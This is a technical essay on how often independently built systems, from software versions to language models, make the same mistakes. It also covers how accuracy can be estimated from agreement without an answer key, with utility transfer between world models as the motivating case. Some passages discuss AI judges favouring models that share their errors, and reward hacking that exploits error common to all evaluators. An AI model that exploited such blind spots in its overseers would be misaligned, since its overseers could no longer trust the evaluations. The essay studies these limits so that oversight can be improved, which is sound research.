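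Alignment programs have also been tested against references for decades, which helped developers improve them and learn how well a given level of agreement indicates accuracy. A threshold such as 0.8 comes from that experience. There is no reason to expect the same threshold to work for world models, where the methods may be less accurate and their errors more alike.

The distance argument carries over to utility functions because it is mathematical and doesn't depend on facts about proteins. If two transferred utility functions are far apart by a measure that obeys the triangle inequality, at least one must be far from what the designers wanted. Researchers would need new measurements to learn how strongly closeness indicates a correct transfer. They could create pairs of simulated environments with a known mapping and a known goal, run several correspondence methods, and record how often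 the methods that agree transfer the goal correctly. The correct answers would be certain, but the environments might be easier than the ones that matter, which is the same problem biologists have with simulated evolution.

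## How often separately built systems make the same mistakes

Most of the alignment programs in the last section share parts of their design, so it isn't surprising that they share mistakes. Systems that people build separately might share fewer. Software engineers relied on this in N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs for the same specification and uses the output that most of them produce. If the programs fail independently, most of them will almost never fail at once.

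### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

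Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. At these failure rates, independent programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. Instead, two or more failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had been independent, they would probably never have failed together.

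Majority voting still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.07% for single programs and 0.004% for groups of three that vote. The rate fell by a factor of about 18, but it would have fallen by a factor of more than 600 if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults they found appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a line both when the angle between them is 180 degrees and when it is zero. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so one teacher or one group of friends can't explain them.

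Critics argued that a more disciplined development process would have prevented most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA group had since tested 20 programs, written at four universities with a method close to the one the critics favoured, and had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. They added that programs can fail together without containing the same fault. Many of the faults that caused joint failures in their own experiment looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs.

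How can programmers who never speak to each other produce programs that fail together? One reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that every program has a 7% chance of failing on each of these, and that no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.07% of all inputs, as in the experiment. Multiplying the two failure rates suggests that two programs will fail together on one input in two million. But they actually fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² of inputs, or about one in 20,000, which is a hundred times as often. In general, if θ is the chance that a program fails on a particular input, two programs fail together with probability

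E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence predicts, and the second measures how much inputs vary in difficulty. Separate development makes the programs independent on any one input, but it doesn't remove the second term. Knight and Leveson's programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

Testing may also increase the proportion of a program's remaining faults that other programs share, even as it improves every program. Compilers and tests probably catch careless slips, which differ between programmers, more easily than misunderstandings, which many programmers share. Correspondence methods could change in the same way as developers test them on the same benchmarks.

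In two earlier experiments, researchers had accepted an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, so they could not have noticed a shared mistake.

### The same wrong answer

A launch decision has only one wrong answer, so systems that get it wrong always agree, but most questions have several wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models pick the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards.

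| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | mostly 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face made the same mistakes more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM. Errors were also correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted jobs.

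Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agree most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while accuracy mattered much more. Two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 14 points more often than two average models did, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

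A few pairs of models agreed almost completely when both were wrong. A Google model and one from another company, Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Models with different names may therefore not have been built separately.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure is

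κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracies. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 65%, of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, κ is 0.28. The full version uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just its first choice.

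Despite this trend, agreement between better models can be stronger evidence. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on 40% of questions, both are wrong on 24%, and half of those joint errors are identical. When they agree, they are right 79% of the time. Now suppose two strong models are each wrong on 10%, both are wrong on 6%, and four fifths of the joint errors are identical. When they agree, they are right 95% of the time, because they make far fewer errors, even though those errors are more alike. Someone who assumes the errors are independent, however, will expect an even higher figure.

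Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge free-text answers from 39 others without showing them the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. An AI model's approval is therefore weak evidence that a mapping is correct if the method that produced the mapping relies on a similar model.

### Nine judges and fifteen estimators

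*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the shared errors of a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so by the effective-number formula the nine models carried as much information as 2.18 independent ones.

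All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and all correct on 290 of them, so they all chose the same wrong label on the other 29. About 9% of the unanimous answers were therefore wrong, compared with roughly 0.02% if the judges' errors had been independent. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as the best single judge (71.8%).

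Rewording the instructions, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers hardly changed the effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The two pairs from the same family had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

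*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found even less effect of family. Fifteen models answered 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can easily look up. Each model answered each question hundreds of times, which separated its average error on a question from the scatter of its individual answers. The average errors of two models correlated at 0.83, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family (0.833) and pairs from different families (0.825). A few questions with enormous or tiny answers inflate these figures, and measures that limit their influence give 0.64 to 0.67.

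Part of the shared error came from all 15 models overestimating quantities below a million and underestimating those above a billion. Removing this tendency still left correlations of 0.60 to 0.69. Once the question and run were fixed, the remaining scatter in different answers from the same model was almost uncorrelated. Much as with the 27 programs, answers to any one question are independent but share whatever error that question tends to produce.

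These models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters and ran without extended reasoning. Kohli's panel included models as old as GPT-4o. The numbers may differ for the strongest current models.

### Sorting the causes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. It lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible explanations, but doesn't separate their effects. Some of the correlation may also come from how error is measured, which is the predicted probability minus the outcome, scored as 0 or 1. If three forecasters give 50% for every toss of a fair coin, their errors correlate perfectly even though none has made a mistake.

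Each of five likely causes would require a different comparison.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Common training data | Systems with the same architecture and objective that learn from separate data |
| Common architecture | Systems with different architectures that learn from the same data with the same objective |
| Common objective | Systems with the same architecture and data that learn with different objectives |
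| Difficulty of the item | The same systems on items of equal difficulty, or people and AI systems on the same items |
| Errors in the answer key | The same answers, scored again with a corrected key |

Four models made many of the same errors about writing systems, and the suspected cause is web text common to their training data. Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions, whereas about five would be expected if they had erred independently at their overall error rates. In 75 of these cases, the models answered yes to whether a script was used for religion, and the answer key had no.

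Fukui argues that the models learned to associate unfamiliar scripts with religion because the web contains many descriptions of sacred scripts such as Hebrew and few of the everyday uses of lesser-known ones. He points out that the models differed more in which scripts they knew well than in which kinds of question they got wrong. His explanation is plausible, but all four models learned from web text, so there was no model trained on other data to compare them with. A general tendency to answer "yes" could also explain part of the pattern. The answer key is debatable too, since a script with mainly secular uses may still appear in religious texts. Without the religion question, 97 unanimous errors remained, so that question can't explain the whole result.

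None of these studies compared otherwise identical models trained on separate collections of text. Collections that don't overlap would be hard to find, because two companies that crawl the web independently will still collect many of the same pages.

**Architecture.** Kim and colleagues' figure of 7.6 points is suggestive, but many models on Hugging Face are adapted from other models, so two that share an architecture may also share training data or even most of their parameters. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) comes closer to the right comparison. It followed models of several architectures through training and found that their predictions went through similar phases. However, it measured how closely the predictions tracked simple statistics, such as the frequency of short word sequences, not whether the models gave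 the same wrong answers. The result suggests that a new architecture may not make a model very different, but it doesn't show how much architecture contributes to shared errors.

**Objective.** Most language models first learn to predict the next word, and many then learn from human ratings. None of these studies changed the training objective while keeping everything else the same. A practical comparison would measure shared errors in the same group of models before and after training on human ratings.

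Systems can also make the same mistakes because they misunderstand the task in the same way. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models had to estimate the effect of one variable with the others held fixed. One shared error was confusing this effect with the variable's overall association with the outcome. Subtracting the part of the errors that fitted this mistake lowered the correlations between the models' errors on real datasets whose variables were closely related. The correlations persisted in a randomised test, so they also had another cause. Researchers could try the same subtraction on correspondence methods if they suspected a particular shared mistake and could score the mappings against a reference.

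Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. He then simulated judges that were independent on items of similar difficulty, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy of independent judges, or 13.5% with finer difficulty categories. He also drew ten human labels at random for each item. These labels had only the item in common, and ten of them were worth 5.8 independent ones. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the models.

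How hard people find an item therefore explains little of the models' shared error. But some items that people find easy may still be hard for every language model, and a measure of human difficulty would miss them. Knight and Leveson's experiment is better evidence that difficulty alone can cause shared errors, because their programmers worked separately and had varied backgrounds, though they may have learned some of the same misconceptions.

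Some wrong options can also be more tempting than others. *ADAGE* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about proverbs, with some wrong options deliberately close to the right one. In Arabic, these near-matches accounted for 34% of errors, compared with 27% for options chosen from unrelated groups. Models that were wrong also tended to choose the same option, which *ADAGE* attributes partly to the design of the options. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because a few random choices rarely spread evenly across the options.

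The letter beside an answer option can affect models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options in a test of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors followed the letter rather than the question. This pattern depended mainly on one small model, so letter preference is probably not a general explanation of shared mistakes, but rotating the options is an easy way to check for it.

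Errors in the answer key can make independent models look as if they share mistakes. Suppose the key is wrong for 4% of four-option questions, and the models' real errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each really right 60% of the time will give the same answer in 37% of the cases where the key marks both wrong. For two models that are each right 96% of the time, the figure is 92%, because most of their apparent errors are correct answers to questions with a wrong key. Errors in the key can therefore produce the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, although these numbers don't show that they did.

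The Fermi study checked its answer key by flagging questions on which the models agreed closely with each other but differed from the key by a factor of 30 or more. It flagged 29 questions, or 5.5% of the total. Four had answers that could be verified elsewhere, and the models were right on all four. Removing all 29 reduced the average shared error by only 5.3%, so errors in the key were not its main cause. The check would have missed any question on which the models and the key made the same mistake.

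### When methods share a model or data

All these studies measure answers to questions, not mappings. Their questions usually have two to ten possible answers, while even two small world models can have thousands of possible mappings between them, so the percentages can't simply be carried over. The percentages are most relevant to a correspondence method that asks a language model which part of the new world model matches "charger". For other methods, the studies mainly provide reasons to suspect shared errors and ways to look for them.

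Two correspondence methods may use the same pretrained model even if they differ mathematically. Suppose both use the model to embed a written description of each location, and then one matches distances while the other extends a few known pairs. If the model gives "charging point" and "power socket" nearly the same embedding, both methods could send the robot to a socket it can't use. Both depend on the pretrained model, just as Avery's experiments depended on the same extract.

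Using another company's pretrained model for one of the methods would be sensible, but Kohli's results suggest the gain could be small. If the correlations among his judges also applied here, two methods using models from the same family would be equivalent to 1.39 independent methods, and two using models from different families would be equivalent to 1.44. A method that ignores language and matches only transitions would probably be a better second method, if it is accurate enough.

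If the two world models learned from the same data, they are likely to resemble each other, which makes the correct mapping between them easier to find. But a mistake in the data can then appear in both. Suppose a glass door reflects the charger, and the robot's recordings lead both models to include a second charger behind the door. The correct mapping matches these imaginary chargers to each other, and good methods will agree on it. The methods are right about how the models correspond, but their agreement is not evidence that the second charger exists.

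Both models may also fail to distinguish the charger from the right end of the corridor if the charger is always there in their shared data. New recordings with the charger elsewhere could reveal the difference.

Knight and Leveson noted that hardware engineers look for ways in which backup components could fail together and change the designs to prevent this, rather than relying on chance to make the components fail differently. Schupbach similarly advises choosing a method that can rule out a particular rival explanation. People comparing correspondence methods could also report agreement separately for states that are likely to be hard for every method, such as rarely visited locations or rooms that look alike.

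The methods should also produce their mappings before exchanging information. In the Fermi study, teams of five copies of the same model saw each other's estimates and revised their own over two further rounds. The spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared on each question hardly changed.

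## Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

The studies in the last two sections could count errors because they had an answer key. Statisticians have long tried to estimate error rates without one, using only which observers agree with each other. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records, where several observers may note the same fact and any of them may be wrong. The EM (expectation maximisation) algorithm starts with provisional answers, such as the majority view, and estimates each observer's error rate from how often they depart from those answers. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

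*Measuring the reliability of clinical data* points out that two observers aren't enough to estimate accuracy from agreement alone, because many combinations of error rates would produce the same agreement between them. Three independent observers are enough, and the paper gives the example of three radiologists who separately evaluated the same series of patients.

### Three methods, three agreement rates

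Suppose a robot's goal is to stay in the workshop. Three correspondence methods each decide, for thousands of locations in the new model, whether the location belongs to the old model's workshop. About half of them do. Assume that each method mistakes inside for outside as often as the reverse, and that the methods' errors are conditionally independent. If methods 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

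a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

This becomes simpler if we replace each agreement rate a with c = 2a − 1, which is zero when two methods agree half the time:

c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

The other two pairs give similar equations. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels everything about methods 2 and 3:

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

Suppose methods 1 and 2 agree on 74% of locations, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, and p₁ = 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for method 2 and 0.7 for method 3. None of this requires knowing the correct answers. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived an equivalent formula in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014).

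With 1,000 locations, the estimate for method 1 would typically be off by two or three percentage points by chance alone. The error would be larger if neighbouring locations tend to be right or wrong together, since the calculation treats every location as independent.

The formula gives only the square of 2p₁ − 1, so a second solution fits equally well. Methods with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would agree with each other exactly as often as methods with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Platanios and colleagues exclude the second solution by assuming that every method does better than chance. This assumption is usually reasonable, but it could fail if all three methods confused left with right.

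### When two of them share a bias

Now suppose methods 1 and 2 share a bias. Their accuracies stay the same, but they are both wrong on 6% of locations instead of the 2% expected if they were independent. This raises their agreement from 0.74 to 0.82 but doesn't change either method's agreement with method 3.

| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate with the shared bias |
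|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Method 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Method 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The estimated accuracies are now too high for the two methods that share a bias and too low for the independent one. Someone who dropped the method with the lowest estimate would lose the only independent check. The estimates also imply that methods 1 and 2 are right over 99% of the time when they agree, but the true figure is 93%.

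*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a similar problem with Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well the items in a test agree with each other. Clustered errors can raise alpha, so the AI judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate.

An impossible result, such as an accuracy above 100% or the square root of a negative number, is one warning sign of shared bias. But with the accuracies in this example, the estimate for method 1 exceeds 100% only when methods 1 and 2 agree on more than 87.5% of locations. They can't agree on more than 90%, even if method 2 makes every mistake that method 1 makes. The two methods would therefore have to share nearly all of method 1's errors to produce an impossible estimate.

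Some of the estimated error rates were impossible when Platanios and colleagues tested the formula on NELL, a system that sorts noun phrases from the web into categories such as "river" and "beverage". This happened even though NELL's classifiers use different clues, such as the adjectives or verbs that appear near a phrase, and its developers had tried to make them err independently.

### What a fourth method adds

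Three methods give three agreement rates and three unknown accuracies, so no information is left over to test the assumptions. Four methods give six agreement rates for four unknowns. If all four err independently, then

c₁₂c₃₄ = c₁₃c₂₄ = c₁₄c₂₃.

Suppose a fourth, independent method is right 75% of the time. Without the shared bias, all three products are 0.096. The bias raises the product containing c₁₂ to 0.128 and leaves the other two unchanged, and this mismatch shows that something is wrong.

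These numbers still don't show which pair shares a bias. They fit equally well whether methods 1 and 2 share errors, as they actually do, or methods 3 and 4 share errors and methods 1 and 2 are independent, with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.85. A fifth method that shares errors with none of the others would identify the pair, since the three products would match in any group of four that leaves out method 1 or method 2. But people would have to know that the fifth method is independent, or have enough other methods to test that.

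Platanios and colleagues handle dependent errors differently, treating the rate at which each group of methods fails together as a separate unknown. This leaves more unknowns than equations, so they choose the solution in which errors are as close to independent as the agreement rates allow.

This worked well on NELL. Across 15 categories, the estimates for four classifiers were off by an average of 0.5 percentage points, and they always ranked the classifiers correctly. The formula that assumes independence was off by 2.8 points, although it used only three of the classifiers. On a harder task, eight classifiers predicted from brain scans which of two passages from a novel people had been reading. The estimates were off by 4.4 points with all eight classifiers and by 11 points with only four.

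However, choosing the most independent solution can't correct the estimates in the example with three methods. The estimates of 0.96, 0.85 and 0.67 fit the agreement rates perfectly with no dependence, so this procedure would choose them. Knowing how often all three methods agree wouldn't help either, because for yes-or-no answers that rate follows from the three pairwise rates. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) criticises the independent solution on similar grounds, because two classifiers' error rates don't determine the correlation between their errors.

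### Many methods and a cartel

With dozens of methods, it is easier to look at all the agreements at once. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, score each answer as 1 or −1 and calculate the covariance between every two classifiers, a measure of how much their answers vary together. If their errors are conditionally independent, the covariance of classifiers i and j is

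(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1),

where π is a classifier's average accuracy on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases, and b is the share of "yes" cases minus the share of "no" cases. Apart from its diagonal, the whole table of covariances then follows from one number per classifier. Those numbers rank the classifiers by accuracy, provided most of them are better than chance. They also serve as weights for a vote, or as a starting point for EM, which can otherwise get stuck in a local optimum as de Blanc's search did. *StackingNet* uses the same calculation for today's AI foundation models.

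If only one location in a hundred matches "charger", the factor 1 − b² is about 0.04, so every covariance is 4% of what it would be if half the locations matched. Estimating accuracy would then take far more data, and a new world model may not have enough locations.

In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) also used covariances among three classifiers at a time, which let them recover b itself and each classifier's separate error rates on "yes" and "no" cases. They proved that the pairwise figures aren't generally enough when there are more than two possible answers. Most mappings have many more, so researchers would have to break them into yes-or-no questions or use more complicated statistics.

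Parisi and colleagues also asked what happens if some of the classifiers form a "cartel" that predicts something other than the truth. The same mathematics applies when nobody intends this. Correspondence methods that all match ends with ends are in effect predicting where the end of the corridor is.

A cartel adds a second pattern to the covariances. If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth and there are enough data, the calculation follows the stronger group and ignores the other. A group's strength is the sum of (2 × accuracy − 1)² over its members, with cartel members' accuracy measured against the cartel's target. In simulations with 100 classifiers, the weighted vote was nearly perfect with a cartel of 20, but every approach failed when the cartel was large enough.

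A minority of methods that share a target other than the truth can outweigh a majority that follows the truth. Ten truth-following methods that are each right 70% of the time have a strength of 10 × 0.4² = 1.6. Three methods that each hit their shared target 95% of the time have a strength of 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so they would get nearly all the weight. The covariances would reveal two patterns, but not which one follows the truth.

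### Hidden teachers

*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) adds a middle layer of hidden "teachers" to the model. Each classifier is an imperfect copy of one teacher, and the teachers are conditionally independent given the truth. Classifiers with the same teacher tend to share its mistakes. To find these classifiers, Jaffe and colleagues compare products of covariances for four classifiers at a time, as in the example above, and add up the mismatches for each pair. A high total suggests a shared teacher. After grouping the classifiers by teacher, they estimate each teacher's answers from its group, and then the teachers' accuracy.

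They tested this on an open competition to detect cancer mutations, with over 100,000 cases in each dataset. In one dataset with 124 classifiers, the pairs with high totals were reliably the ones whose errors depended on each other, as the answer key later showed. Combining the classifiers by group also reduced errors. The table gives balanced error, the average of the error rates on "yes" and "no" cases.

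| Dataset | Majority vote | Earlier method that assumes independence | Grouping by teacher | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| S2 | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| S3 | 4.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.5% |

Finding the groups gets harder as one of them grows. In simulations with 20 classifiers, results were close to the best possible when up to six shared a teacher and worse when more did.

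In the extreme case, all the methods have the same teacher. Jaffe and colleagues note that if the teacher is always right, their model describes ordinary independent classifiers. But the agreement rates would be the same if the teacher were wrong. Suppose three methods copy their teacher correctly 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and the teacher is right 60% of the time. The methods agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of locations, as before, so the formula gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their real accuracies are 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54. Adding a hundred more methods with the same teacher would not correct the estimates, because their agreement rates would fit the same pattern.

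### Error common to every method

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved a general result of this kind for AI judges that give numerical scores: without outside information or further assumptions, nobody can work out from the scores how much error the judges have in common. They write each score as the true quality of a response, plus a constant for that judge and prompt, plus an error that varies between responses. Adding any amount h to a response's true quality and subtracting h from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

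The proof also applies to transferred utilities. If every correspondence method values new 5 one point too high, the resulting utilities are the same as if new 5 were worth one point more and every method had valued it correctly.

Disagreement between judges reflects only the errors they don't share, so it can be a misleading guide to risk. Suppose four judges have individual errors with a variance of 4 and no shared error. By Afrin and Shihab's formulas, their average score has an error variance of 1, and their disagreement, measured as the spread of their scores, is 3. If the individual errors instead have a variance of 1 but the judges also share an error with a variance of 4, disagreement falls to 0.75 while the error variance of the average rises to 4.25.

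Shared error does more damage when someone searches for the option with the highest score, because options that the judges overrate are more likely to come out on top. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on the expected overestimate, and this limit grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of options. Going from 10 options to 1,000 raises the part of the limit that comes from searching by a factor of about 1.7. An agent does this kind of search when it looks through its new model for the state with the highest transferred utility.

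If the outside information is a single noisy measure of true quality, its noise looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. Two noisy measures solve this, as long as their errors are independent of each other and of the judges' errors, because only the judges' real errors then appear in both comparisons. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact automatic check and a separate judge. For a mapping, the two measures might be the designers' answers about some of the states and visits to those same states.

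### Proving shared errors from contradictions

People can sometimes prove that a model made an error without knowing the right answer. A model that accepts both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72 must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, by Matt Gorbett, Sina Shaham and Suman Jana, extends this check to pairs of models. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood, which the paper calls false agreement. The share of claim pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the models' rate of false agreement. Unlike the estimates above, this bound doesn't assume that errors are independent.

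The bound misses shared errors that are consistent. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim, and both accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true claim, and the contradiction proves that both models erred. In the other four, at least one model accepts only the false claim, and without an answer key its verdict looks the same as a correct one. If both models do so, their agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled verdicts can't determine how often this happens. The only certain upper bound on false agreement is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, which is usually too high to be useful.

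They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on claims from five datasets. This gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They read each model's verdict both from its answer to a yes-or-no question and from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity to tell true claims from false ones. Four of the datasets had suitable contradictory pairs.

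For the models' own answers, the lower bound accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, partly because the models tended to say yes to everything and so often contradicted themselves. When Gorbett and colleagues removed this tendency, the range fell to 30% to 78%. For probes it was 5% to 77%. A reader trained to answer consistently rarely contradicts itself, so the bound can be close to zero even if it often shares errors with another reader. On the three harder datasets with contradictory pairs, typically 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted after the correction was false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

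The same data provided a test of Dawid and Skene's approach. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the better one, so the better model's estimated error rate should be an upper limit on false agreement. On film reviews, actual false agreement exceeded this limit for about two thirds of the model pairs, whichever way the verdicts were read. The approach apparently counted some shared errors as correct answers.

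Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With one kind of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With the other kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. By the joint error formula given earlier, a fall of 0.1 in correlation should reduce false agreement by only about one percentage point here. False agreement in individual cases ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to which two models to combine.

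Reading the probes instead of the answers lowered false agreement more, from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

Gorbett and colleagues also tried to pick out the shared errors among claims that both models accepted. A detector trained on examples from the same dataset ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, but only about 65% of the time on datasets it hadn't seen. A simpler score measured how close the less confident probe came to rejecting the claim. It ranked the false claim higher 71% or 77% of the time, depending on the kind of probe, and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. Examining both models together worked no better than examining the better one alone. These results don't contradict Afrin and Shihab, because the detector uses internal activity as well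 as verdicts, and the probes had already learned from labelled claims.

### Contradictory matches

In a later paper, also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) used a related idea. If two categories are mutually exclusive, classifiers that put one item in both must have made at least one error.

A similar check might work for mappings, though this is only an analogy. Suppose the old model treats "left end" and "right end" as incompatible states. Researchers could use two correspondence methods to test, separately for each old state, whether a given new state matches it. If both methods match the same new state to both ends, they share at least one error.

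The same limits would apply here. A method that must choose a single old state for each new one can never produce this kind of contradiction, so the check would find no errors however wrong the method was. The check would also miss the error in the corridor, where all the methods consistently put the charger at new 5. Finally, things that are incompatible in the old model may be compatible in the new one. Classical physics treats waves and particles as different kinds of thing, so a check based on it would count an error whenever two methods matched an electron to both.
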